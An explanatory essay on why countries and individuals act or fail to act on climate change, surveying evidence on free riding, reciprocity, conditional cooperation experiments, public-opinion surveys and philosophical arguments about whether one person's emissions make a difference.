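In a 2025 paper, Melnick found that countries passed more climate laws in years after others had passed more, whereas formal models predict that a country does less when others do more. He counted the laws of 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024. The strictness of policy followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 10 covering 49 countries and the EU, a one-point rise in the other countries' average went with a rise of about 0.84 points in a country's own score a year later, after he allowed for each country's own trend.

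Many things could push countries in the same direction at once, including cheaper solar panels and the deadlines for pledges under the Paris Agreement. Controlling for a steady trend does not remove the effects of such shocks. Melnick treats these results as a check on an assumption and does not claim to have found a cause.

One study used American elections to examine whether governments free ride on climate policy. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 gave other governments reason to expect less climate action from the United States, and Joe Biden's in 2020 gave them reason to expect more. Free riders would have done more after Trump's victory and less after Biden's. The study detected no change in other countries' climate lawmaking after Trump's victory. After Biden's, the chance that a country adopted a climate law in a given month rose by about seven percentage points, compared with an average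 of about 12 per cent over the period.

The Biden result is evidence against both simple free riding and the view that governments ignore each other. But the estimate uses about four years of data on each side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic recovery, when governments spent heavily on clean energy, and the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, for which most countries updated their pledges. Melnick found similar results after allowing for month-by-month differences and national trends, but neither adjustment can fully separate the effect of the election from that of a one-off summit a year later.

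His explanation is that governments learn from one another. They do not know how well investment in clean energy will pay, and when one country invests heavily, others take this as a sign that it expects a good return. In a simplified version of his model, two countries make efforts a₁ and a₂. Country 2 gets a benefit of E√(a₁ + a₂), where E is what it expects from the switch to clean energy, and each unit of its own effort costs c. Its best choice is

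a₂ = (E / 2c)² − a₁

If E is 4 and c is 1, country 2 wants a total effort of 4, so when country 1 makes an effort of 1, country 2 adds 3. If country 1 raises its effort to 2 and country 2 learns nothing from this, country 2 cuts its own effort to 2, as a free rider would. If the news instead raises E to 5, country 2 wants a total of 6.25 and increases its own effort to 4.25. Country 2 increases its effort only if E rises above about 4.47, which means that country 1's decision must raise country 2's expectations by more than about 12 per cent.

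South Korea's ruling party won the 2020 election on a green investment plan openly modelled on the European Union's, and officials from both sides then met to compare policies. South Africa first pledged to limit its emissions in 2009, and may have been partly influenced by similar pledges from China, India and Brazil. Neither case shows that a government was reciprocating other governments' actions. Korean ministers could have copied Europe's plan because they thought it was likely to work, in which case they would not have needed assurance that Europe would keep its side of a bargain.

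Melnick also found that countries have stricter policies when more of their citizens think climate change is serious. That fits his model, but the same pattern would appear if governments simply listened to their voters.

The Paris pledges are another place to look for reciprocity. Houser and colleagues compared each country's pledge with the International Energy Agency's projection of its emissions from before the agreement. For every tonne that the United States promised to avoid in 2030 under its original pledge, the rest of the world promised 3.9 tonnes. The figure was between 2.5 and 3 tonnes under the updated pledges and between 7 and 10.8 tonnes for 2050 targets. They conclude that American policy can lead other countries to reduce emissions.

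A ratio of this kind cannot show that other countries were responding to American pledges. The United States produces about an eighth of the world's emissions, so if every country pledged the same percentage cut without looking at anyone else's pledge, the rest of the world would still promise seven tonnes for each American tonne. The figure of 3.9 suggests only that the United States promised proportionally more than other countries did.

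The climate negotiations are better evidence. The United States and China spent nine months working out their pledges together and announced them on the same day in November 2014. That looks like reciprocity between the two largest emitters. By the time the Paris conference opened a year later, 151 countries had announced pledges, but many would have done so anyway because all countries had agreed in 2013 to prepare them before the conference.

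In *The Power of Peers*, Van Coppenolle (2025) tested whether countries' climate pledges moved closer to those of similar countries. She rated each pledge by how much the world would warm if every country were equally ambitious. In the second round, a country's pledge was about 0.27°C more ambitious for each degree of extra ambition its regional neighbours had shown in the first. Countries also moved towards those with similar levels of democracy and similar voting records in the United Nations, though only the regional result held up in all her checks. Belonging to the same international organisations or negotiating groups made no detectable difference, which weakens the case that climate talks build mutual trust.

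Countries tended to make weaker second pledges when others in their income group had made ambitious ones. Free riding among economic competitors might produce this pattern, but Van Coppenolle does not draw that conclusion, and her results are only correlations. Neighbouring countries, for example, may have similar pledges because they have similar weather, industries and voters.

Governments explain their climate pledges differently to different audiences. Aldal, in *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, applied Aklin and Mildenberger's predictions to statements from the five countries that strengthened their pledges in 2022: Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. All five used the language of both collective action and domestic conflict. They talked more about collective action at international summits than at home, so an official's call at a summit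 for everyone to do their share may reflect the setting rather than the government's reasons. The two democracies, Australia and Norway, talked more about domestic conflict than the other three did. Melnick and Smith (2025), in *Shaming Paris*, model pledges as choices that leaders make for domestic political reasons.

### After the United States left Paris again

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. By then he had also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 United Nations climate convention, on which the agreement is based. This is the third time that American policy has allowed a test of whether governments behave as free riders, after 2001 and Trump's first withdrawal.

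Governments owed new pledges under the Paris Agreement in 2025, and the submissions completed its first five-year cycle, as C2ES's *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025) describes. But many were late, and together they fell far short of what would keep warming well below 2°C, according to Imperial College London's *COP30* (2025).

The largest remaining emitters set stronger targets than before, with reservations. China promised in September 2025 to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035, its first target for an absolute reduction. In November the EU's environment ministers agreed on a 90 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2040, but allowed foreign carbon credits to count for up to five percentage points of the cut and asked for a year's delay in extending the carbon market to petrol and heating fuel. The EU also brought its carbon border charge fully into force in January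 2026.

In April 2025 Canada abolished the carbon tax that households paid on fuel, after the opposition had campaigned against it for years. American tariffs dominated Canadian politics that spring, but the government kept the carbon price for large factories, which compete with American ones. If fear of American free riding had driven the decision, cutting the factories' carbon price would have been the more obvious first step.

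This looks like neither a collapse nor an attempt by other governments to make up for the missing American effort. That would fit domestic politics deciding most of the outcome, but it also fits free riders whose best choice hardly depends on what others do. The European concessions are ambiguous in the same way as Sweden's lower tax for industry. Governments made them in response to complaints from motorists and manufacturers at home, but the manufacturers were complaining partly about foreign competitors who pay nothing for carbon.

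Governments may also have expected the withdrawal to be temporary, because Biden had reversed the first one in 2021. Trump signed the order only three weeks before the new pledges were officially due, so officials had already done much of the work. A late pledge in 2025 could mean a government was waiting to see what others would do, or that its ministry was short of staff.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

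The theories make different predictions about events other than inaction. The table shows how a government would respond if it behaved purely in one of the four ways.

| Type of government | A large country quits | Polluting industries lose influence at home | Another country's strict policy turns out badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | Does the same or slightly more | No change | No change |
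| Reciprocator | Does less | No change | No change |
| Follows the domestic balance of power | No change | Does more | No change |
| Learns from others | Does less, if it loses faith in clean energy | No change | Does less |

American withdrawals are good tests of reciprocity, but they do little to distinguish free riding from distributive conflict, because neither theory predicts much response from other countries. Changes within countries are more useful. Researchers could compare countries where a coal or oil industry declined for reasons unrelated to climate policy, such as an exhausted mine, with otherwise similar countries where the industry survived. If policy became much stricter only where the industry had declined, that would support distributive conflict, and free riding could not explain it. The stricter policy would have to cost the country more than it gains by acting alone,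 though, because both theories allow for some low-cost measures.

Two Swiss referendums come close to a test of this kind. In June 2021, voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised charges on petrol, heating oil and flights. Two years later, 59 per cent approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and offered subsidies for new heating systems. Switzerland's tiny share of the world's emissions and its temptation to leave the work to others were the same in both votes, but the second law changed who would pay. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made gas expensive between the votes, so the change in who would pay may not fully explain the different result.

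Small, rich countries with no coal, oil or heavy industry would be an especially good test of free riding. If their governments are free riders, they should do almost nothing beyond the emissions cuts that pay for themselves, because so little of the damage from their emissions falls within their borders. If domestic opponents are the main obstacle, these countries should have the strictest climate policies in the world. Drivers and homeowners can still object, as they did in Switzerland, so a researcher would also have to measure the costs to ordinary households.

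The European border charge may help show whether free riding or domestic lobbying better explains inaction within a single country. It lowers the cost of domestic carbon pricing for exporters of steel and cement, but not for industries that sell at home. If governments hold back mainly because of what other countries do, they can be expected to price carbon first in the exposed industries, especially where exports to Europe are large. If they hold back because the steel lobby is too powerful, the policy can be expected to arrive late or full of exemptions even in those industries.

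The most direct evidence would be what ministers said to one another in private. A decisive document would record a government dropping a measure because other countries were not doing the same, even though its own industries did not oppose the measure. Aklin and Mildenberger used archives, but many of the relevant files have only recently become available or are still closed. The British government releases most of its papers after 20 years, so those from when Europe was building its carbon market are only now reaching the National Archives.

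## Whether the public holds back because others do

Even a minister who wants to act alone has to consider whether voters will pay while people in other countries do not. Voters who refuse for that reason may be free riders or conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators would pay if they expected others to, but they look the same as free riders while nobody is paying.

### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

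Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to tell the two apart. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student put into a shared project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. The students played once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

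Each student first decided how many tokens to give without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table showing how many they would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. In each group of four, one randomly chosen member gave the amount their table listed for the others' average, and the other three gave the amount they had first chosen. Any entry in the table could therefore cost the student real money, so a selfish student would have written zero for all 21 averages.

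| Type | Students | What they wrote in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | More when the others gave more |
| Free rider | 13 | Zero, whatever the others gave |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | About as much as the others up to 10 tokens, then less and less |
| Other | 3 | No clear response to the others |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly. Most gave a little less, which Fischbacher and colleagues describe as a self-serving bias. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combines 17 repetitions of the experiment, covering more than 7,000 participants. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave generously whatever the others did.

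### Why conditional cooperators play a different game

The money payoffs in this experiment form a prisoner's dilemma, but players may care about more than money. Wolff (2017) points out that two players who both want to match each other exactly are in equilibrium whenever they give the same fraction of what they have.

The ten-player chip game works the same way. A player loses five cents on each chip they buy. Suppose every player also feels guilty about buying fewer chips than the others, and the guilt is as bad as losing eight cents for each missing chip. Each player then does best to buy as many chips as the others buy on average. If everyone buys ten chips, or everyone buys none, nobody wants to change how many they buy. So these players are in a coordination game, like the stag hunt.

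But whether cooperation can last in the chip game depends on how guilt grows with a player's shortfall, the number of chips by which they fall short of the others. In *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?*, Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni (2025) describe one model in which guilt rises in proportion to the shortfall and another in which it rises with the square of the shortfall, and they treat the difference as a matter of convention. If guilt is worth 2.5 cents times the square of the shortfall, buying one chip fewer than the others saves five cents and adds 2.5 cents of guilt, while buying a second chip fewer saves another five cents but adds 7.5 cents of guilt. Every player therefore buys one chip fewer than they expect the others to buy. If they start by expecting ten and then expect whatever the others bought in the previous round, nobody is buying any by the tenth round.

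A few free riders can have a similar effect. If nine players exactly match the average purchase of the others and the tenth never buys, each of the nine sees an average one-ninth below their own purchase and cuts back by that much each round. After ten cuts, their purchases have fallen from ten chips each to about three.

Fischbacher and colleagues think most people are willing to cooperate, but that contributions fall over time in almost all repeated public goods experiments because of free riders and self-serving bias.

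Some researchers think the players are confused. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his colleagues had people play against computers, so that nobody else could benefit from their contributions, and about half still looked like conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, attribute the decline in contributions over time mainly to players learning how to earn more. Another team replied that hardly any of its players had misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 per cent of the players in one of that team's studies got a comprehension question wrong, even after passing a quiz on the rules.

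Participants' confusion probably inflates the share of conditional cooperators, so one half is not a reliable estimate for the general public. The share also depends on the stakes. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that people reciprocate more often when they have less to gain by defecting and when defecting would hurt the other player more. They conclude that conditional cooperation is not a fixed trait, so people who match a stranger's contribution in an experiment may not support matching another country's carbon tax.

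### What people want their own country to do

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) brings together polls from 26 countries on whether people thought their own country should act on climate change if others did not.

| Survey | Act whatever others do | Act only if others do | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 12 European countries, 2009 | 79% | 21% | Not offered |
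| 16 rich and poor countries, before the 2009 Copenhagen summit | 86% | 8% | 4% never act, 3% act only if others don't |
| United States, average of nine surveys, 2002–2013 | 80% | 13% | 7% never act |

In the Copenhagen survey, people who expected climate action to raise energy prices were at least as likely as others to want their country to act alone.

Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans how the United States should respond to what most other countries did about their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries kept their use the same, 64 if they cut it a little and above 70 if they cut it a lot. The average did not fall if other countries burned more. About 23 per cent of the sample consistently wanted more American effort when others did more, and 55 per cent gave the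 same answer in every case. Another 5 per cent consistently wanted less effort when others did more, as free riders would if each further cut brought a smaller benefit. The sample had too many Democrats to represent the country, although the pattern was similar among Republicans.

Strategies like GRIM rely on countries polluting more when others do, which few Americans seem to support. When Tingley and Tomz described a country that had broken its promise and greatly increased its use of fossil fuels, only 3 per cent of the Americans they surveyed wanted to respond by burning more, while 37 per cent wanted to cut off trade with it. Support for ending trade rose to 51 per cent when the country had promised its cuts in a treaty.

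An experiment published in 2013 by the political scientists Bechtel and Scheve seemed to show more concern about what others do. People in France, Germany, Britain and the United States judged possible climate agreements. Support was higher for agreements that included more countries and that imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed the data and found that people preferred wide participation by about the same margin regardless of how much the agreement would cost their household.

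Both results can be true because the questions differ. Bechtel and Scheve's participants compared agreements, and almost anyone would choose the one with more countries. In the two-country game, A gains 2 when B cuts, whether or not A does, so even a free rider prefers a treaty that binds B. Someone who wants their own country to cut emissions whatever happens will also prefer that treaty, because it does more for the climate. Support for sanctions is also consistent with both results, since a sanction hurts the country that broke its promise, whereas burning more coal in response would hurt everyone. If about a fifth of people are conditional cooperators, they are enough to raise average support for a wide treaty while most people's views stay the same.

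Some evidence suggests that the public does hold back because others do. In *The social dilemma of climate policy*, a survey of 604 people in Germany and the United States, even people who worried about climate change were reluctant to support policies at home if they believed that citizens of the other country opposed them. But people often assume that others think as they do, so opponents of a policy may simply have expected foreigners to oppose it too.

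Very few people in any of these surveys describe themselves as free riders. If voters want their country to act regardless of what other countries do, then their fear of foreign free riding cannot explain weak policy, and domestic political conflict is a likelier cause. But people give up nothing by telling an interviewer that their country should act, so the surveys may overstate their support.

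### What people think others would pay

In 2021 and 2022, Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, another 6 per cent would give a smaller amount, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. The share who said yes averaged 62 per cent in the richest fifth of countries and 78 per cent in the poorest fifth.

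Andre and colleagues also asked people to guess what share of their fellow citizens would give the 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low, and it was too low in every country. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but believe that most others don't.

The gap could matter a great deal if most people are conditional cooperators. Someone whose guess was one percentage point higher was 0.46 points more likely to be willing to pay. If guessing higher makes people more willing, closing the 26-point gap would raise the share of willing people by about 12 points, from 69 to 81 per cent. But the influence could also run the other way, since people who are willing to pay may assume that others are too.

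The underestimate may have little to do with the climate. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five experiments that Kevin Tiede and two colleagues ran with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In the first, 37 per cent of participants said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 per cent gave it when they had the chance. Participants guessed that 34 per cent would say they were willing, which was slightly too low, and that 23 per cent would actually give, which was far too high.

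Tiede and his colleagues think that people who are unsure of a proportion guess near the middle, so they underestimate large proportions and overestimate small ones. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) tests another explanation, that people mostly meet others who agree with them. In its model, this leads people to underestimate support only if opponents of climate policy keep to themselves while supporters seek out opponents, which is implausible. The paper therefore adds to the model the tendency to guess near the middle and news coverage that gives opponents too much prominence.

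The difference between 37 and 4 per cent is consistent with free riding, but it would also occur among conditional cooperators. Someone willing to give 1 per cent if everyone does has no reason to donate to a charity on their own, but would vote for a tax that everyone had to pay. A free rider in a prisoner's dilemma might vote for that tax too, because it would make everyone else pay. Low donations and high support for government action are therefore not enough to determine which game people are in. Some participants may also have distrusted the charity or wanted more time to decide.

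### Whether correcting the mistake changes behaviour

If conditional cooperators hold back because they underestimate how many others act, correcting that belief should make them do more. In one American experiment, people who learned how many of their compatriots tried to fight global warming became more willing to act themselves and more supportive of climate policies. The effect was strongest among those who doubted that warming was a threat.

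Later tests have been less encouraging. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) told people in 11 countries what share of the population believed that humans were at least partly causing climate change. Participants had underestimated that share by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Learning the true figure did not make believers more willing to change how they lived or more supportive of government action, though it may have made them very slightly more willing to voice their opinion. People do seem to have believed the information. In a follow-up in Brazil, those who saw it gave estimates about 11 points higher than those who did not, after adjusting for their earlier guesses.

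Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues ran a similar test around the 2021 German election, reported in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*. Half of 2,801 people saw a page of poll results showing strong support for climate action. Two weeks later, their estimates of public support for climate action and for three specific policies were still 2 to 3 points higher than the other half's. The page had no detectable effect on their own views of those policies, or on their plans to fly less, change energy supplier or leave the car at home. Germans had not been especially pessimistic before the test, guessing that 33 per cent of people wanted to ban sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, when 28 per cent did.

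These two experiments are weak tests of conditional cooperation because participants learned what others believed or supported, not what others had paid. The German study also raised optimism by only 2 to 3 points. If each extra point raised a person's own willingness by 0.46 points, willingness would rise by only about 1 point, which a survey of that size would probably not detect.

Tiede's last two experiments came closer. Some participants learned that 68 per cent of people were willing to give 1 per cent of their income, others learned that only 4 per cent had done so, and the rest learned neither. Those who saw the higher figure said they were more willing to give. But *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, an earlier version of the same study, reports that the figures had no effect on actual donations. When so few people donate, though, only a large effect would be easy to detect.

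Correcting people's beliefs about public support can also discourage them. In an experiment on carbon taxes, participants who had underestimated public support donated no more after learning the real figure, while those who had overestimated it donated less. Conditional cooperators might respond this way if they are self-serving, acting on bad news about others and ignoring good news. The correction did make participants more willing to attend discussions of climate policy with their peers.

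Other widely cited climate messages have also had little effect on people's attitudes. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, repeated studies of three highly cited messages with 3,216 people and found little sign that they worked. They then tested the ten most cited messages on 13,544 people, and six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points.

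People do hold this mistaken belief about others, but it is probably not the main thing that stops them from acting. Conditional cooperators may need to see others contribute repeatedly before they contribute themselves. Tiede thinks practical obstacles matter more. In a University of Erfurt press release, he argues that the challenge may be less to convince people than to make climate-friendly behaviour easier.

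### Threats that build up too slowly to notice

People may also neglect slow risks for reasons unrelated to what others do. In *Missing the Slow Train* (2016), the futures researcher Robert Olson argues that human brains respond poorly to gradual change. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who thinks people react most strongly to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and sudden. Influenza sometimes kills more than 40,000 Americans in a year without causing much alarm, but a terrorist attack with a germ weapon that killed a few dozen people would dominate the news. Nobody causes climate change in order to do harm, and the warming from one year to the next is slight.

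The researcher David Rejeski suggested that changes slower than about 2 or 3 per cent a year tend to escape public attention. Few people noticed that the world was losing just under 1 per cent of its forest a year, while American college fees made headlines when they were rising by more than 6 per cent a year. His threshold is a rough estimate from a few examples. People also receive a bill for college fees, which may explain the attention better than the rate of growth does.

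If inattention rather than free riding explains inaction, people should neglect a slow danger even when they would keep all the benefit of preventing it. Robert Olson's list of slow problems includes diabetes, which affected 285 million people in 2010 and would affect 592 million by 2035, according to one forecast. Most of the benefit of avoiding diabetes goes to the person who avoids it, so people can't leave the effort to others. Olson also lists ageing bridges and water pipes. Pipes decay even though a city that repairs its own gets most of the benefit.

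These examples show that people can neglect a risk without free riding, but they don't show that inattention is the cause. Someone may know the risk of diabetes and still prefer to enjoy sugar now, and a mayor may know about the pipes but expect to leave office before they burst. Robert Olson himself notes that political appointees in the American government stay for two years on average. Reminders could distinguish inattention from impatience, because they would prompt inattentive people to act but not impatient people, who already know about the danger.

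The inattention account also predicts that people will do more after a sudden disaster, even if it barely changes what they gain by acting, and then lose interest. Free riding predicts no such burst of effort unless the disaster changes what people expect to lose. The students in Milinski and Innocenti's experiment behaved somewhat as the inattention account predicts, paying more just before a possible loss and less afterwards, but they knew the rules and the schedule of losses throughout, so they cannot have overlooked the danger.

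Inattention is hard to reconcile with the surveys. The 89 per cent of respondents who wanted their government to do more about global warming had noticed it. Inattention can explain inaction only if people recognise the danger when an interviewer asks and forget it when they vote or shop. Making the danger more vivid does not seem to be enough either. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, American sceptics who read news articles about the climate came to see the problem as more serious but did not become more supportive of climate policies or change their behaviour.

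## How much one person's sacrifice can change

People who have noticed the danger and aren't waiting for others to act may still do nothing, because they think one person's sacrifice would make no difference. If they are right, the sacrifice is pointless even for a generous person.

### Ten tonnes of carbon dioxide

The world will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), published by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Someone who emits 10 tonnes a year, more than a typical European and less than a typical American, accounts for about one part in 4.3 billion of that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C, so 10 tonnes add about 4.5 trillionths of a degree, too little for any instrument to detect.

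The philosopher John Broome's essay *The focus on emissions* (2023) uses a social cost of carbon of $185 a tonne, an estimate from the research institute Resources for the Future. At that price, the 10 tonnes do $1,850 of damage, or about $0.0000002 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. An emitter who bears an average share of the damage would save only that much by stopping. With Bilal and Känzig's figure of $1,367 a tonne, the saving is still less than two millionths of a dollar. If the whole world stopped emitting for a year, each person would save about $965 on average at $185 a tonne.

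A selfish person faces an extreme form of the ten-player game here. A chip in that game returned half its price to the buyer, but someone who spent one cent to avoid the 10 tonnes would get back about 1/45,000 of that cent.

The other $1,850 of harm is still real even though it is spread thinly. About half of the $185 per tonne comes from deaths, and Broome estimates that each tonne shortens people's lives by about four hours in total across the world. One year's 10 tonnes would shorten other people's lives by 40 hours, and the 560 tonnes that a typical European emits in a lifetime would shorten them by about three months. He calls the estimate very rough because he had to work backwards from another team's published results.

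Mother Jones' *Here's Some Depressing Math* (2021) reports a higher estimate of one extra death for every 4,434 tonnes. At that rate, the yearly emissions of 443 such people would kill one person. The two estimates match only if each death takes away about two years of life. If each death took away ten years, the second estimate would imply a loss of about 20 hours of life per tonne. The loss also depends on what governments do. Broome's *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024) summarises his 2021 paper, which estimated that one average American's emissions take away six or seven years of life in total if the world does very little about climate change, but only about half a year if it makes a moderately strong effort.

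Broome thinks the $185 estimate is probably too low. Economists usually value lives by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, which gives less weight to deaths in poor countries. Broome (2024) criticises the American government's own figure for this in *The value of life in the social cost of carbon*. The estimates also leave out the small chance that climate change destroys civilisation.

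### The claim that one person makes no difference

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He considered the moral principles that might forbid it and found none he could defend. One was the duty not to cause harm, but he argued that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any harm from climate change, since the floods will come without it and it could not cause them by itself.

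*It's Not My Fault* accepts that an act can be wrong even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause harm. If five people are pushing a car over a cliff with a passenger inside, and three would be enough, a sixth who joins in surely does wrong. The paper attributes the difference between this person and the Sunday driver to the fact that the sixth person intends harm and does something unusual, while the driver does neither.

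Freiman (2024) also denies that people have a duty to cut their own emissions, because doing so requires sacrifice and does nothing meaningful for anyone's welfare. This is awkward for people who judge acts only by their results, because it implies that if a drive gives pleasure and does no harm, it would be wrong to stay at home. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss this difficulty, which climate ethicists call the problem of inconsequentialism.

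The philosopher Derek Parfit had already criticized the reasoning behind it in 1984, with a case that *What Is the Point of Helping?* retells. Many wounded people lie thirsty in a desert. Many other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the wounded. If there are a thousand wounded, one pint gives each an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. Parfit thought it was a mistake to withhold the pint for that reason, because tiny benefits to very many people add up. The $1,850 is spread over even more people.

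He also warned against dividing a joint result equally among those who produced it. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, the fifth has not saved five lives, and should have gone to help someone else. The social cost of carbon avoids this error because economists calculate it by comparing a world with one more tonne of emissions to a world without that tonne.

### Whether every case has a threshold

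Some harms increase in steps, so most acts change nothing and a few change a lot. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. If he sells 75 in a day, any one customer could have prevented the third order by buying nothing, but if he sells 67, no single customer could have prevented an order. A shopper who doesn't know the total has one chance in 25 of affecting 25 chickens, an average of one chicken. A bigger crate lowers the chance and raises the effect by the same factor, so the average stays the same.

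The same reasoning applies to climate change. If every billion tonnes of carbon dioxide caused one more disaster costing $185 billion, 10 tonnes would have one chance in 100 million of causing one, and the average damage would again be $1,850.

Kagan believes that every case of collective harm involves such triggers. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which seems to add too little current for the victim to feel. With all the switches off, the victim says he is not in pain. If no single switch made a difference he could feel, he would have to say the same after one switch, after two, and so on up to a thousand, when he is in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel.

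The philosopher Julia Nefsky objected in 2011 that not every case has a threshold. Pain may have no sharp beginning, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* gives a climate example, in which one person's act might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making the flooding worse for anyone.

A piece of arithmetic counts in Kagan's favour. Let H(k) be the harm when k people have acted, with no harm when nobody has. Then

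H(n) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(n) − H(n − 1)]

If the total harm is large, the steps cannot all do zero harm. To avoid this conclusion, Nefsky has to deny that the harm has a definite size at every step. Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, replies that people misdescribe these cases. Either many acts each do very little harm or a few do a great deal, and the average harm per act is much the same. Vance (2025) observes that the idea that every switch hurts slightly more is the threshold view taken to its limit, so the two are not really rivals.

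Nefsky's doubt is strongest for harms that vary gradually, such as discomfort. It is weaker for deaths, because a person either survives a heatwave or doesn't, so some of the tonnes of emissions that led to a death must have made the difference.

### Slack and delay

The steps add up to the whole harm, but that doesn't mean the next step will be an average one. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. So there is a threshold, but a customer who knows all this can be almost certain that buying one shirt will not lead Richard to print more.

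Budolfson argues that real supply chains work like Richard's business. Meat spoils on shelves or ends up as dog food, and ranchers often raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, regardless of price. This slack can absorb one shopper's decision. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew the day's sales would be exactly 66 without them would do no harm by buying a chicken. He thought such cases were rare, but Budolfson thinks they are normal.

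We probably can't assume that one person's sacrifice cuts emissions by the average amount without looking at how the particular market works. But slack in the market matters only when the person's choice affects emissions indirectly. An airline may fly the same plane with one more empty seat, whereas a driver who leaves the car at home keeps the carbon dioxide from that petrol out of the air, at least until somebody else burns the fuel. Even a small chance of making a difference gives a person some reason to act. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) argue that the strength of that reason is proportional to the expected benefit.

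Nefsky discusses another of Budolfson's arguments, which applies directly to the atmosphere. If one car trip pushed emissions past a threshold, somebody else's would have done so a moment later. The world emits 43.3 billion tonnes a year, or about 1,370 tonnes a second, so avoiding 10 tonnes would delay the crossing by about seven thousandths of a second.

Broome replied that the weather is chaotic, so even a tiny delay could change where a storm strikes. *Collective Action and Climate Change*, in Philosophy Now, also relies on chaos. Nefsky answers convincingly that a random disturbance is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out.

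Two other replies work better. The first is that a delay shared by everyone is not obviously worthless. Postponing the extinction of 8.3 billion people by seven thousandths of a second would give them nearly two more years of life in total. Parfit would presumably count those years, but someone who thinks seven thousandths of a second is worth nothing to anyone will say the total is worth nothing too.

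The other reply is that emissions will eventually end. Once they do, nobody else emits another tonne a moment later, and the planet stays 4.5 trillionths of a degree warmer than it would have been. Nefsky accepts a version of this. She thinks a threshold is highly unlikely to fall exactly where emissions peak, and concludes that one drive has a tiny chance of making things worse. How much that chance matters depends on the size of the disaster.

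### A catastrophe with an unknown threshold

Suppose a catastrophe begins when future emissions reach some threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 4 trillion tonnes, enough to add about 1.8°C of warming. Suppose also that the world's total future emissions end up somewhere in this range. If one person adds u tonnes and the range is R tonnes wide, the chance that their emissions are decisive is u/R. For 10 tonnes, this is one in 400 billion.

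If the catastrophe killed 5 billion people, the 10 tonnes would cause an average of one eightieth of a death. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that Shulman and Thornley use, that comes to $87,500. There may be no such threshold in the range, so the table adjusts the figure for the chance that there is one.

| Chance that the range contains the threshold | Average damage to the world from 10 tonnes | Average damage to the emitter |
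|---|---|---|
| 100% | $87,500 | $0.00001 |
| 10% | $8,750 | $0.000001 |
| 1% | $875 | $0.0000001 |
| 0.1% | $88 | $0.00000001 |

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change, one in a thousand over a century, is closest to the last row. On that estimate, the catastrophe adds only about 5 per cent to the $1,850 of ordinary damage. If the risk were 10 per cent, the catastrophe would matter far more than everything in the $185 estimate. The figures ignore later generations, and counting all the people whom extinction would keep from being born would make them much larger.

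An emitter's expected personal benefit from avoiding 10 tonnes of emissions is negligible. Suppose avoiding them costs $100, and the catastrophe is sure to kill the emitter, who values their own life at $7 million. Paying is worthwhile for them only if the 10 tonnes have at least a 1 in 70,000 chance of triggering the catastrophe. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range, that range can be no wider than 700,000 tonnes, which the world emits in less than nine minutes. In experiments with groups of ten, a precisely known threshold gave players a selfish reason to contribute. It might do so for a few large countries, but it cannot do so for billions of individuals.

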